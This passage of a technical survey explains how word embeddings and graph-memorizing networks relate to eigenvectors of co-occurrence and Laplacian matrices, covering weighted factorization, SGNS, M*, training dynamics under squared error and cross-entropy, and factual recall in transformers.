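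This matrix has a mode of strength 0.6 that contrasts cold with hot and a mode of strength 1.8 that contrasts frigid with torrid. With equal weights, a one-dimensional embedding separates frigid from torrid and leaves cold and hot at the same point. Weighting each error by the product of the two words' probabilities makes an error between two common words count 16 times as much as one between two rare words. Leaving out the cold–hot mode then adds 0.058 to the weighted error, while leaving out the frigid–torrid mode adds 0.032, so the best one-dimensional embedding separates cold from hot instead.

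### Weights that are a product of word factors

In that example the weights have the form g_i g_j, with one factor per word. Gillis and Glineur (2010), in *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard*, note that such weights reduce the problem to an unweighted one. The reason is that each factor can move inside the square:

g_i g_j (M_ij − X_ij)² = (√g_i M_ij √g_j − √g_i X_ij √g_j)²

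Multiplying a matrix's rows and columns by positive numbers doesn't change its rank, so the solution is to multiply each entry M_ij by √g_i √g_j, keep the d strongest modes of the scaled matrix, and then divide each entry by the same factor.

The most interesting case is the ratio target with weights p_i p_j. In this section P_ij is the joint probability of words i and j, not a transition probability, and D is the diagonal matrix of the word probabilities p_i. The scaled target is

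√(p_i p_j) (P_ij / (p_i p_j) − 1) = P_ij / √(p_i p_j) − √(p_i p_j)

The first term on the right is an entry of D^(−1/2) P D^(−1/2), which equals the normalized adjacency matrix S from the earlier sections because dividing all the counts and degrees by the same total does not change S. The second term is the contribution of S's trivial mode. The vector with entries √p_i is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue 1, and it has length one because the probabilities sum to 1. Subtracting the second term removes this mode and leaves the others unchanged.

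The best approximation therefore uses the remaining eigenvectors of S, which are also those of the symmetric-normalized Laplacian. Finally, dividing out the scaling multiplies each eigenvector by D^(−1/2), making it an eigenvector of the transition matrix and the random-walk Laplacian.

So the weights alone can turn a PMI-like target into a normalized-Laplacian prediction. In the four-word corpus "cold cool warm hot", the ratio minus 1 is 2 for cold–cool, 0.5 for cool–warm and −1 for pairs that never occur together. The mode that slopes from cold to hot puts cool at 0.78 of cold's distance from the centre if the weights are equal. If the weights are p_i p_j, the fraction is exactly half, which is also the random-walk Laplacian's value.

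### Correspondence analysis

Statisticians call this calculation correspondence analysis and have long used it to plot tables of counts. They usually apply singular value decomposition to the scaled matrix, whose entries (P_ij − p_i p_j) / √(p_i p_j) are called standardized residuals.

Qi and colleagues note that if the word vectors are scaled by the full singular values, the distance between two words approximates a chi-squared distance, which compares their rows of the transition matrix and gives more weight to differences in rare contexts. They also note that dividing a word's vector by √p_i changes its length but not its direction. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so embeddings built from the symmetric-normalized and random-walk Laplacians give the same cosine similarities, provided neither is centred.

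When the ratio P_ij / (p_i p_j) is near 1, its logarithm is close to the ratio minus 1, so correspondence analysis is close to factorizing PMI with weights p_i p_j. Qi and colleagues compared both methods with equally weighted PMI, SGNS and GloVe. They used three English corpora of 17 million to 16 billion words, with vocabularies of 11,000 to 15,000 words and a window of two. They measured how well cosine similarities between the vectors agreed with four sets of human similarity ratings. The last column gives the average of the twelve resulting correlations, with singular values split evenly between word and context vectors for the methods that allow it.

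| Method | Target | Entry weights | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence analysis | Ratio − 1 | p_i p_j | 0.42 |
| Weighted PMI | PMI, unseen pairs set to zero | p_i p_j | 0.43 |
| Unweighted PMI | PMI, unseen pairs set to zero | Equal | 0.49 |
| Unweighted positive PMI | Positive PMI | Equal | 0.51 |
| Correspondence analysis of square-rooted counts | Ratio − 1, from the new counts | p_i p_j, from the new counts | 0.52 |
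| SGNS | PMI − log k | Its own | 0.49 |
| GloVe | Log count | Its own | 0.41 |

Each correlation uses the number of dimensions that worked best on that set of ratings. The researchers tried up to 10,000 dimensions for the spectral methods but only 200 to 600 for SGNS and GloVe, so small differences mean little. Adding weights to the PMI factorization lowered the correlation from 0.49 to 0.43, which is harder to dismiss. This drop surprised Qi and colleagues because Salle and Villavicencio had argued that errors on frequent words should count for more.

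They attribute this to a few extreme entries that dominate the leading modes. In the smallest corpus, the word "the" alone accounts for more than 30% of the third dimension of weighted PMI. In correspondence analysis, "agave" accounts for 98% of the first dimension, and the most extreme entry pairs "agave" with itself. In graph terms, a word that occurs mostly near itself is almost a separate component, and S gives such components eigenvalues close to 1. Taking square roots of the counts shrinks the extreme entries, and the correlations rise to match those of positive PMI.

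The first modes in a normalized-Laplacian prediction for a whole vocabulary can therefore each describe a single unusual word. The risk is smaller for a dozen months or the nodes of a small graph, but embeddings of a large vocabulary with fewer dimensions have to use some of them for such words before they can represent anything else.

### The weights in SGNS

The weights in SGNS come from how often training presents each pair. Landgraf and Bellay (2017), in *word2vec Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling is a Weighted Logistic PCA*, read each presentation as a trial that succeeds if the pair came from the text and fails if it was a negative sample. Per real pair in the corpus, the number of trials for words i and j is P_ij + k p_i p_j, and the share of successes is

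y_ij = P_ij / (P_ij + k p_i p_j)

Ordinary principal component analysis fits a low-rank table to data by least squares. Logistic principal component analysis does the same for yes-or-no data. It fits a low-rank table of log-odds by maximizing the probability of the observed successes and failures. Landgraf and Bellay rearranged the SGNS objective into exactly this form:

Σ (P_ij + k p_i p_j) [ y_ij x_ij − log(1 + e^(x_ij)) ]

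where x_ij is the dot product. The log-odds of y_ij are log(P_ij / (k p_i p_j)), or PMI − log k, which is Levy and Goldberg's target again. The new information is the weight in front of the square bracket.

GloVe's weight for a word pair depends only on the pair's count. It rises as the count to the power 3/4 until it levels off, typically at a count of 100, so a pair seen once has about 3% of the maximum weight. In SGNS, the weight also depends on the words, and a pair of common words seen once has more weight than a pair of rare words seen once. Landgraf and Bellay argue that this makes sense because a low count is much less likely to be an accident for two common words than for two rare ones.

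Eigenvectors don't solve the SGNS problem in general, for two reasons. First, the weights P_ij + k p_i p_j are not a product of one factor per word, because P_ij depends on the pair. Second, the loss is not a squared error, so the penalty for a given error depends on the dot product's value. The second derivative of the loss gives an effective squared-error weight, which changes during training. When the dot products are near zero, this weight is proportional to P_ij + k p_i p_j. Near the target, it is P_ij k p_i p_j / (P_ij + k p_i p_j), which is zero for pairs that never co-occur.

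Gillis and Glineur proved that the general problem is NP-hard even with fixed weights, squared errors and a rank-one approximation, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case. The problem can also have several local minima, which equal weights rule out. According to *Variable projection framework for the reduced-rank matrix approximation problem by weighted least-squares* (2025), filling missing entries with zeros and applying singular value decomposition gives a useful starting point but not the best fit. The modes also no longer form an ordered list, because the best two-dimensional fit need not contain the best one-dimensional fit.

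### When the weights matter

*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) expresses SGNS, softmax and GloVe as versions of one weighted fitting problem. In each, the weights don't change the target matrix, and they affect the solution only if the target's rank is higher than the embedding dimension d.

How much the weights matter therefore depends on how quickly the target's modes weaken. Freyaldenhoven studies a model in which every document mixes K topics and two words co-occur if they appear in the same document. The ratio matrix minus 1 then has rank exactly K − 1 and no negative eigenvalues, so K − 1 dimensions are enough to reproduce it whatever the weights. The logarithm in the SGNS target generally destroys this low rank, but in Freyaldenhoven's simulations the target was still approximately low rank, which would limit the influence of the weights.

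An experiment on real text suggests that the weights still matter a good deal. *Matrix Factorization using Window Sampling and Negative Sampling for Improved Word Representations* (Salle, Idiart and Villavicencio, 2016) compared two ways of factorizing the same positive PMI matrix. One was singular value decomposition, which weights all errors equally. The other, LexVec, minimized squared errors by gradient descent but visited word pairs as SGNS does, through a sliding window and negative samples, so it weighted the errors similarly to SGNS. Both produced 300-dimensional vectors from Wikipedia for about 302,000 words.

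When the matrix and the training both used a window of two, LexVec solved 80.0% of semantic analogies and singular value decomposition solved 46.0%. On grammatical analogies, the scores were 58.4% and 44.5%. LexVec also agreed better with human judgments on all nine word-similarity tests, though only by 0.01 to 0.06. This comparison keeps the matrix the same, unlike Levy and Goldberg's comparison of SGNS with singular value decomposition. But the training method still differs, because LexVec made only five passes over the text from a random start, so the weights may not account for the whole difference in scores.

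This result seems to conflict with that of Qi and colleagues, who found that weights made PMI embeddings worse. One likely reason is subsampling, which deletes many occurrences of common words before training. At the setting Salle and colleagues used, subsampling keeps only about 1.4% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 5% of the text. Common words such as "the" therefore had much less weight in LexVec than the factors p_i p_j give them.

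### A squared-error version of word2vec

Since the exact SGNS problem has no general solution, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a close approximation of it. When the dot product x is small,

log(1 + e^(−x)) ≈ log 2 − x/2 + x²/8

They apply this to the real pairs, and the matching formula with +x/2 to the negative samples. With k = 1, a pair's contribution to the loss becomes, apart from a constant,

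(P_ij + p_i p_j) x²/8 − (P_ij − p_i p_j) x/2

Completing the square turns this into

(1/8) (P_ij + p_i p_j) (x − M\*_ij)² + constant

where M\*_ij = (P_ij − p_i p_j) / ½(P_ij + p_i p_j). This is the matrix M\* from the first section, and the approximate loss is a weighted factorization of it. The approximation is quartic in the embeddings, because x is already a product of two embedding numbers and the loss contains x².

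PMI is exactly M\* + M\*³/12 + M\*⁵/80 + …, so the two differ much only at extreme values. Qi and colleagues found ratios above 35,000, where PMI exceeds 10 and M\* is just under 2. Karkada and colleagues argue that least squares works better on M\* because the entries of M\* are bounded. On PMI, least squares uses too much of its limited rank to fit pairs that almost never occur.

The weights P_ij + p_i p_j still differ between pairs. Karkada and colleagues therefore allow extra factors that multiply each pair's terms in the loss, chosen to make the total weight the same for every pair. The simplest choice is 1/(P_ij + p_i p_j) for both the real pairs and the negative samples. They also tie the embedding weights, using one vector per word. The best d-dimensional embeddings are then the top d eigenvectors of M\*, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, provided those eigenvalues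 are positive. If the total weights are instead a product of word factors, the scaling argument above gives the best embeddings. For any other weights, Karkada and colleagues say they do not know which approximation training finds.

Tying the weights makes little difference here, because on Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000, M\* has 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues, far more than a 200-dimensional embedding can use. Untied weights can also learn the negative modes. Karkada and colleagues (2026) show that, with a suitable initialization and enough dimensions, the dot products among the word vectors then reproduce |M\*|, the matrix with M\*'s eigenvectors and the absolute values of its eigenvalues.

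### How much equal weights assume

Karkada and colleagues justify equal weights by pointing to word2vec's own adjustments, especially subsampling, which also reduces the influence of common words. But subsampling only partly equalizes the weights. It multiplies a pair's weight by one factor for each word, so it can't remove the part of the weight that depends on the pair. It also keeps each occurrence of a common word with a probability roughly proportional to 1/√p_i, which reduces a weight of p_i p_j to √(p_i p_j), not to a constant.

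The four-word corpus shows how much this could matter. Each row of the table gives the best one-dimensional embedding with tied weights for the same target, M\*.

| Entry weights | Cool's distance ÷ cold's |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.68 |
| √(p_i p_j) | 0.53 |
| P_ij + p_i p_j (the quartic loss without extra factors) | 0.42 |
| p_i p_j | 0.41 |

The combinatorial Laplacian also gives 0.41. Someone who compared the last two embeddings with the unweighted eigenvectors of each candidate matrix would conclude that the network had factorized the combinatorial Laplacian, although the target was M\*. One dimension is an extreme case, and the weights would matter less with more dimensions.

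### The comparison on Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues tested whether equal weights are a good enough assumption for word2vec on real text. They trained 200-dimensional embeddings on 2 billion words from 1.58 million Wikipedia articles, with a vocabulary of the 10,000 most common words and 32 neighbours as the context of each word. They compared word2vec, including its usual adjustments, with their squared-error version and with direct factorizations of three matrices. The first row below gives accuracy on analogies, and the other two give correlations with human similarity ratings.

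| Test | word2vec | Squared-error version | M\* factorized | Positive PMI factorized | PMI factorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google analogies | 68.0% | 65.1% | 66.3% | 50.6% | 8.4% |
| MEN similarity | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.740 | 0.448 |
| WordSim353 similarity | 0.698 | 0.682 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.221 |

Factorizing M\* comes within two points of word2vec on analogies, and positive PMI is 17 points behind. The similarity tests don't distinguish M\* from positive PMI. The very low scores for plain PMI are probably due to the treatment of rare and unseen pairs, since Qi and colleagues set unseen pairs to zero and got correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 on WordSim353 with plain PMI.

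The embeddings' principal components give more direct evidence about eigenvectors than test scores do. In both word2vec and the squared-error version, the words closest to the first component are personal names, the second component is about government, and the third is about geography. Some later components match but are shifted by one position. Word2vec's 11th component, with words such as "combat" and "naval", matches the squared-error version's 10th, and its 12th and 13th match the 11th and 12th. The squared overlaps between the first 60 or so components of the two models are mostly concentrated on matching pairs. Positive PMI's components match word2vec's less well.

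The agreement between word2vec and the squared-error version is no longer apparent by the 100th component, where their lists of nearest words have nothing obvious in common and no model's list forms a recognizable topic. The vocabulary also excludes rare words, for which M\* and PMI should differ most and unequal weights should matter most. The matching components show that the two models agree on broad topics, but the models might still space a small set of words, such as a scale from cold to hot, differently. Karkada and colleagues did not test GloVe.

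### Modes that appear one after another

With equal weights, Karkada and colleagues could also solve for the embeddings at every moment of training. They assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent with very small steps. Suppose first that the initial embeddings already line up with the top eigenvectors of M\*. Let q be the current strength of one mode, meaning the squared length of the embeddings along it, and let λ be its eigenvalue. Then q obeys

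dq/dt = q(λ − q)

This is the equation for logistic growth, and each mode follows it independently of the others. While q is small, it grows exponentially at rate λ. As it approaches λ, the growth stops. From a starting value q₀, a mode takes a time of about

(1/λ) ln(λ/q₀)

to appear. Strong modes have a shorter time, so they appear first.

Small initial values separate the modes in time. For example, if two modes have eigenvalues 2 and 1 and both start at one millionth, the first has reached 99.6% of its final strength at time 10 and the second only 2%. Both are complete by time 20. If they start at 0.1 instead, their growth overlaps, and at time 2 the first is at 74% and the second at 45%.

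Real training starts from random vectors that aren't aligned with the eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues argue that this makes no difference when the initial values are small enough, because the embeddings turn toward the top eigenvectors while they are still tiny, before growing logistically. Their derivation drops terms that become negligible as the initial values shrink, and they leave a fully rigorous proof to future work.

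In the Wikipedia experiments, the embeddings' singular values followed the predicted curves closely. When they started at about 10⁻¹², they rose one at a time, and the loss fell in steps. When they started at about 10⁻¹, the standard size for word2vec, their growth overlapped, but the squared-error version and word2vec still behaved similarly. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) finds the same ordering when a squared-error loss fits the seen-or-unseen table of next-word prediction, with each component appearing at a time inversely proportional to its singular value. The components do not follow the same growth law under cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

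### Stopping early

If training stops at time t, modes with growth times shorter than t are nearly complete and the rest are still close to zero. Stopping early therefore selects the top modes and produces nearly the same embedding as fully training one with fewer dimensions. Karkada and colleagues use this equivalence to study training over time by comparing fully trained embeddings of different dimensions.

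The match is not exact, because a mode in the middle of its growth is weaker than its eigenvalue predicts. In the example with two modes, the ratio of the eigenvalues is 2 to 1, but the ratio of the strengths at time 10 is about 90 to 1. If the network hasn't finished training, a prediction can therefore have the right shapes and order but the wrong proportions. Two modes with the same eigenvalue, such as the sine and cosine on a ring, can also start with different random strengths. The ring then looks like an ellipse while they grow and becomes a circle once both finish growing.

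Karkada and colleagues examined the difference vectors that solve analogies, such as the one from a verb's present tense to its past tense. A few of the top modes carry most of what these differences have in common, and later modes add mostly noise. As the number of modes increases, the shared direction therefore becomes clearer relative to the noise at first, and then less clear.

These results depend on equal weights. Without the extra factors, the gradient of the loss when the embeddings are close to zero is proportional to P_ij − p_i p_j, the target multiplied by its weight. For SGNS with k = 1, this holds exactly, without the quartic approximation. The first modes to grow are therefore eigenvectors of P_ij − p_i p_j, in which common words count for much more than in M\*. In the four-word corpus, the slope from cold to hot has the same shape in this matrix as in the adjacency matrix,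 with cool 0.62 times as far from zero as cold. As a one-dimensional embedding trains on the quartic loss, that ratio falls from 0.62 to a final 0.42, so with unequal weights the matrix that best matches the embedding can depend on when training stops.

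## Networks trained to memorize a graph's edges

In the squared-error theory, longer training adds weaker modes, but with cross-entropy it can do the opposite. The clearest evidence comes from networks that learn only the edges of a graph. These networks are also good for testing spectral predictions, because the adjacency matrix is the whole dataset and there is no window to choose.

### The graphs and the networks

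Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained on pairs of tokens, a node followed by one of its neighbours, and the network learned to predict the second from the first. They used four small graphs, which were a ring of 15 nodes, a 4 × 4 grid, a "path-star" with four paths that meet at a hub, and an irregular graph in two separate pieces.

The networks trained to memorize edges were a one-layer transformer, a plain feed-forward network, Mamba (a recurrent alternative to the transformer), and a simplified relative of node2vec. The node2vec relative had two layers with tied weights, so each node had a single vector. Its width was 100, more than six times the number of nodes in the grid or the ring, so the width did not limit the rank of its dot products. It had no weight decay or other explicit regularization.

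All the architectures learned embeddings that reflected the shape of the whole graph. In the transformer and the two-layer model, the similarity between two nodes fell gradually with their distance along the graph, although no training example covered more than one step. Noroozizadeh and colleagues caution that three-dimensional plots can make embeddings look more global than they are, so they also projected the embeddings onto the graph's eigenvectors. The two-layer model used only two of the 100 available directions for the ring and two for the grid.

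The eigenvectors therefore predict the shapes of the modes but not their strengths. On a ring of 15 nodes, the adjacency eigenvalue of the pair of modes with two waves is 0.73 times that of the slowest pair, yet the trained model drops the two-wave pair entirely.

The larger experiments used path-star graphs with up to 10,000 paths and 12-layer transformers with a width of 384 or 784. After a transformer was trained on edges alone, the embedding of a path's last node was closer to that of the path's own first node than to those of other paths' first nodes. In a separate test, the transformer was trained on 75% of the paths to name the first node when given the last. It then did this for the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy. With its embeddings frozen at random values, it failed even after 50,000 passes through the data.

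### Geometry or a lookup table

A deeper network can memorize edges without this geometry. It can leave the embeddings random and nearly orthogonal, and store the adjacency matrix in a weight matrix between the embedding and output layers. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this associative memory, and the organized embeddings geometric memory.

"Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why" showed that the lookup table was easy to find. With frozen embeddings, the plain network memorized the small graphs in two gradient descent steps. With trainable embeddings, the geometry took 100 to 200 steps to appear. The geometry is also not much more compact. For a ring or a path-star, the two kinds of storage need similar numbers of bits and similar weight sizes, within a factor of about two. The paper therefore leaves open why networks learn the geometry.

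Training settings can determine whether a network forms a geometry or a lookup table. On the ring, a plain network of width 512 formed a geometry without any regularization when its embeddings started with a standard deviation of 0.02. With a standard deviation of 1 and a low learning rate, it formed a lookup table. Raising the learning rate or adding weight decay restored the geometry. So if a deep network's embeddings don't match any candidate matrix, the network may have stored the edges elsewhere. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers mix the two kinds of storage, which would explain why the transformers' geometry is messier than the two-layer model's.

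### Several matrices for one result

Besides the adjacency matrix A and the negative Laplacian A − D of their main text, Noroozizadeh and colleagues use a third matrix. In the appendix they define the Laplacian as

L = (I − D⁻¹A) + (I − D⁻¹A)ᵀ

which is the random-walk Laplacian plus its own transpose. Adding the transpose makes the matrix symmetric, but it also changes the eigenvectors unless the graph is regular.

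In the mode that slopes from cold to hot on the four-word path, it moves cool from 0.50 to 0.72 of cold's distance from the centre. A, A − D and the appendix matrix have the same eigenvectors on the ring, but not on the grid, which isn't regular.

### The update under cross-entropy

The appendix matrix comes from the gradient of the two-layer model. The rows of V are the embeddings, and the score for going from node i to node j is v_i · v_j. In this section, P is the matrix of probabilities given by applying softmax to each row of scores, and D⁻¹A is the graph's transition matrix.

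Suppose training picks the first node uniformly and then picks one of its neighbours at random. It then maximizes

J = Σ_i [ Σ_j (D⁻¹A)_ij (v_i · v_j) − log Σ_k exp(v_i · v_k) ]

The gradient follows in three steps:

1. Differentiate J with respect to the score for i and j. The first term gives (D⁻¹A)_ij and the second gives −P_ij, so the result is the true probability minus the predicted one.
2. The vector v_i appears in the scores of row i, where node i is the input, and in those of column i, where it is the prediction. Its gradient adds up the errors from both, which brings in the transpose.
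3. With learning rate η, one step of training therefore changes V by ηCV, where C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ.

If the initial embeddings are long and nearly at right angles to each other, each node's score with itself is far higher than its scores with other nodes. Softmax then gives the node itself nearly all the probability, so P is close to the identity matrix I. Substituting I for P gives C = D⁻¹A + (D⁻¹A)ᵀ − 2I, which is −L.

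This depends on the size of the initial embeddings. At width 100, a standard deviation of 1 gives the vectors a squared length of about 100, which is long enough. A standard deviation of 0.02, the default in the small-graph experiments, gives a squared length of about 0.04, so all the scores are close to zero and P starts out nearly uniform. C is then D⁻¹A + (D⁻¹A)ᵀ with 2/n subtracted from every entry, where n is the number of nodes. On a regular graph, this matrix has the same eigenvectors as L, but some of its eigenvalues are positive, so those modes grow at first.

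When the embeddings start out long, the eigenvalues of C are all at or below zero, so every mode shrinks, the most jagged ones fastest. As the embeddings become less orthogonal, probability in P moves away from the diagonal, which raises the eigenvalues of C toward zero. The smoothest modes reach zero first and stop shrinking while they still have some length. In the end V contains only these modes, and the gradient CV vanishes because C maps them to zero.

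| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The update is ηCV | Proved |
| C starts at −L | Follows if the initial embeddings are long and nearly orthogonal |
| Softmax leaves the eigenvectors unchanged | Observed on small graphs, then assumed |
| The eigenvalues of C start at or below zero and rise | Argued informally, assuming a nearly symmetric P, embeddings of equal length and roughly equal degrees |
| Only the top modes survive | Observed on small graphs, and argued informally from the other steps |

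### The ring in closed form

On a ring, a direct calculation can replace most of these assumptions. Place the 15 nodes evenly on a circle. Each score then depends only on the distance around the ring, and so does each probability in P, so softmax leaves the sines and cosines as eigenvectors. For the pair with m waves, the eigenvalue of C is

2 [cos(24° × m) − q_m]

where q_m is the average of cos(24° × mk) over steps of k nodes around the ring, weighted by the model's probabilities. The slowest pair stops changing when its eigenvalue is zero, which happens at a squared radius of about 6.1. The table compares the eigenvalues on this circle with those at the two kinds of start.

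| Waves around the ring | Long start (P near I) | Short start (P near uniform) | Final circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.17 | 1.83 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.66 | 1.34 | −0.06 |
| 3 | −1.38 | 0.62 | −0.29 |
| 4 | −2.21 | −0.21 | −0.71 |
| 5 | −3.00 | −1.00 | −1.24 |
| 6 | −3.62 | −1.62 | −1.72 |
| 7 | −3.96 | −1.96 | −2.01 |

No eigenvalue in the last column is positive, so no other mode can grow. The circle also has the lowest possible loss. The loss is convex in the dot products, and at width 100 VVᵀ can be any symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues, so a solution with CV = 0 and no positive eigenvalue in C minimizes the loss. Solutions with this minimum loss differ only by a rotation or by a vector added to every node, and centring removes the added vector.

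So for the ring, the loss and the tied weights produce the two dimensions without a rank limit. But the final circle fits the edges poorly. The model gives each neighbour a probability of 24% instead of 50%, and gives the node itself 40%. This calculation doesn't carry over to the grid, whose nodes have unequal degrees, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave the general case open.

The table also shows that training time has a different effect here than under squared error, where stopping early keeps only the top modes. Under cross-entropy with a small initialization, the pairs with one, two and three waves all grow at first. The pairs with two and three waves must later fade, so stopping early leaves extra modes in the embedding.

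Noroozizadeh and colleagues still give one reason to stop training early. The top eigenvector of −L is nearly constant across the nodes, and its eigenvalue can be slightly above zero, so training for a long time might make all the embeddings alike. On the four-word path, this eigenvalue is 0.08. They say that for the symmetric-normalized Laplacian, the eigenvalue would be exactly zero and the eigenvector constant. The eigenvalue is indeed zero, but the eigenvector is constant only if the graph is regular.

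### How the edges are sampled

The matrix D⁻¹A enters the update because training picks the first node uniformly. If the pairs come from a long random walk instead, node i comes first in proportion to its degree. The same happens if every edge is equally likely to be drawn, in either direction. Each node's term in J is then multiplied by its degree, which turns D⁻¹A into A, up to scale. The update matrix becomes

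C = (A − DP) + (A − DP)ᵀ

When the initial embeddings are long and nearly orthogonal, this equals 2(A − D). The combinatorial Laplacian in the main text and the symmetrized random-walk Laplacian in the appendix are therefore each correct for a different way of sampling. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe drawing the two-token sequences uniformly, which suggests that edges are equally likely and gives A − D, but their derivation draws nodes uniformly. On the four-word path, the starting matrix places cool at 0.41 of cold's distance if edges are drawn uniformly and at 0.72 if nodes are.

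Sampling changes how much errors in each row contribute to the loss. A network that could fit every row exactly would predict D⁻¹A in both cases, but a tied two-layer model can't, so it has to trade errors in some rows against errors in others.

### Why path-star graphs strain the theory

In the largest path-star graphs, the hub has 10,000 neighbours and every other node has one or two, so the assumption of roughly equal degrees fails. With equal degrees, the eigenvalues of D⁻¹A + (D⁻¹A)ᵀ lie between −2 and 2, so subtracting 2I leaves none above zero. Here, the hub has an entry of about ½ with each of its 10,000 neighbours, which produces an eigenvalue of about ½ × √10,000 = 50. A mode concentrated around the hub would therefore grow rapidly at first. This doesn't happen if training samples edges uniformly, because A − D never has a positive eigenvalue.

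The modes that distinguish the paths are zero at the hub, so the problem doesn't affect them. In the leading ones, all the nodes on a path have the same sign, which explains why the first and last nodes of a path are close together. This is true of A, A − D and the appendix matrix, so the similarity between the two ends of a path doesn't show which matrix the network follows.

The 10,000 paths also produce 9,999 independent modes with this leading eigenvalue, and the transformers, with at most 784 dimensions, could not represent them all. The theory predicts how values change along a path, but not which combinations of paths the network keeps.

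### Tied weights, untied weights and zigzags

As with word embeddings, a two-layer model can learn negative modes only if its weights are untied. A deeper network can learn them even with tied weights, because a layer in between can multiply one direction by a negative number.

Negative modes help because the training data contain no edges from a node to itself. For two linked nodes, the adjacency matrix has 0 on the diagonal and 1 off it. The positive mode contributes ½ to all four entries, so on its own it scores each node as high with itself as with its neighbour. The negative mode subtracts ½ on the diagonal and adds ½ off it, so the two modes sum to the adjacency matrix.

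In larger graphs, modes with strongly negative eigenvalues alternate in sign from node to node, placing neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found this pattern in a transformer with untied weights, where neighbours had very low or even negative similarity. These modes come from the same matrix as the smooth ones, and the network ranks them all by the absolute value of their eigenvalues, so the embedding reflects the graph even though it can look as though the network has learned nothing about it.

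To test the explanation, Noroozizadeh and colleagues added a self-edge to every node of the ring and trained the plain network again. The zigzag faded, and the similarities fell smoothly with distance. This happens because the self-edges add 1 to every eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix without changing its eigenvectors. On the 15-node ring, the slowest pair goes from 1.83 to 2.83, while the most jagged pair goes from −1.96 to −0.96. In absolute value, the jagged pair goes from slightly larger than the slowest pair to about a third as large. They suggest that this may also explain why adding identity statements to training data helped models with two-step reasoning in earlier work.

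### Untied weights after long training

The weights of the two-layer model settle at a finite size when they are tied, whereas the scores in Zhao and colleagues' softmax analysis grow without limit. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this difference curious, but tied weights can account for it. To minimize the loss, the gap between the neighbours' scores and all other scores, including the node's score with itself, has to keep growing. Tied weights prevent this because v_i · v_j can't exceed the average of v_i · v_i and v_j · v_j, but untied weights allow it if there are enough dimensions.

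In the limit of long training, only the table of seen and unseen pairs matters. When a network memorizes edges, each context is a single node and the words that follow it are its neighbours, so this table is the adjacency matrix. The table doesn't depend on how the first node is sampled or on any edge weights, so the choice between D⁻¹A and A no longer matters.

The centred table generally only approximates the exact limit. That limit is the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values in which each context gives all its seen words the same score, at least 1 higher than the score of any unseen word. Zhao and colleagues proved that the centred table is this matrix when every possible set of k words follows exactly one context. A graph with n nodes has only n contexts, so it meets this condition only if it consists of separate pairs or links every node to every other. The proof therefore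 does not cover rings and grids, for which the case for the centred adjacency matrix rests on a conjecture and on numerical results for other data.

In one such simulation, with ten words and ten dimensions, gradient descent moved the scores toward the predicted direction, while their finite part converged to the values that give seen words their correct relative probabilities. Zhao and Thrampoulidis followed a two-layer transformer as it learned sentences about plants and animals. The transformer had separated plants from animals by epoch 20 and learned finer distinctions, such as which animals live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. That order fits their squared-error result, in which stronger modes are learned first.

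In *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models*, Choi, Wang and Huang (2026) studied cross-entropy training of models that predict the next word from the current one alone, using embeddings with fewer dimensions than there are words. They proved that if the weights are untied and the dimension is at least a constant times the square root of the vocabulary size, then with high probability training removes more than seven-eighths of the excess loss of a uniform guess.

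Their theorem assumes weight decay, a low-rank table of log probabilities and a positive probability for every possible next word. A sparse graph violates the last condition, since most pairs of nodes have no edge. Choi and colleagues also measure only prediction quality, so their result shows that short embeddings can learn to predict well but doesn't establish which eigenvectors those embeddings follow.

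### Facts with several relations

An edge records only that two nodes are linked, while a fact such as "Marie Curie's birthplace is Warsaw" also specifies how. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studied a one-layer transformer that memorizes such facts. The facts covered 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, and each relation matched every subject with a random attribute from a shared pool.

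They proved that an embedding dimension proportional to R log N is enough for N subjects and R relations. In their construction, each subject's vector is a combination of the vectors for its R attributes. The feed-forward layer uses the relation in the question to select the matching attribute.

Trained networks behaved much like this. With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to memorize every fact, however many relations were tested. With embeddings frozen at random values, memorizing the facts for 16 relations took at least 512 dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues also varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, with eight relations. The dimension needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings were trainable, and as a power of that number when they were frozen.

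Swapping attributes gave more direct evidence. When they edited the part of a subject's vector that encoded one attribute, the network's answer changed for the corresponding relation and stayed mostly the same for the others. They then froze the network, drew a new random set of facts and built subject vectors to encode them. The feed-forward layer recalled many of the new facts without further training, so it had learned a general way to select attributes.

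The errors of smaller networks fit the same account. With 16 relations and 24 to 48 dimensions, 78–84% of the wrong answers were the right subject's attributes for a different relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

These embeddings are highly organized, but they need not be organized by the leading eigenvectors of a co-occurrence matrix. Linking each subject to all its attributes, regardless of relation, would give a random graph with no small group of dominant modes apart from the flat one. Keeping only 128 of its 4,096 modes would therefore lose most of the facts. The network can do better because it encodes each relation differently within the subject's vector, whereas a single adjacency matrix merges all the relations.

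To look for similar structure in pretrained language models, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map for each relation from the model's internal vector for a subject to the output vector for the answer. On Wikipedia facts that three models already answered correctly, the map ranked the first token of the right answer highest 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. The signal was weaker in the input embeddings than in the middle and later layers. Unlike the swapping experiments, these results are correlations, so they don't show that the models use this structure to recall facts.

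## Language models given a graph in the prompt

The networks in the previous section learned a graph by changing their weights. A language model can also learn a graph from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The model isn't trained on the graph's edges, so a target matrix can't be derived from a loss and must instead be derived from how the model's layers process the prompt.

### Unrelated words on a grid

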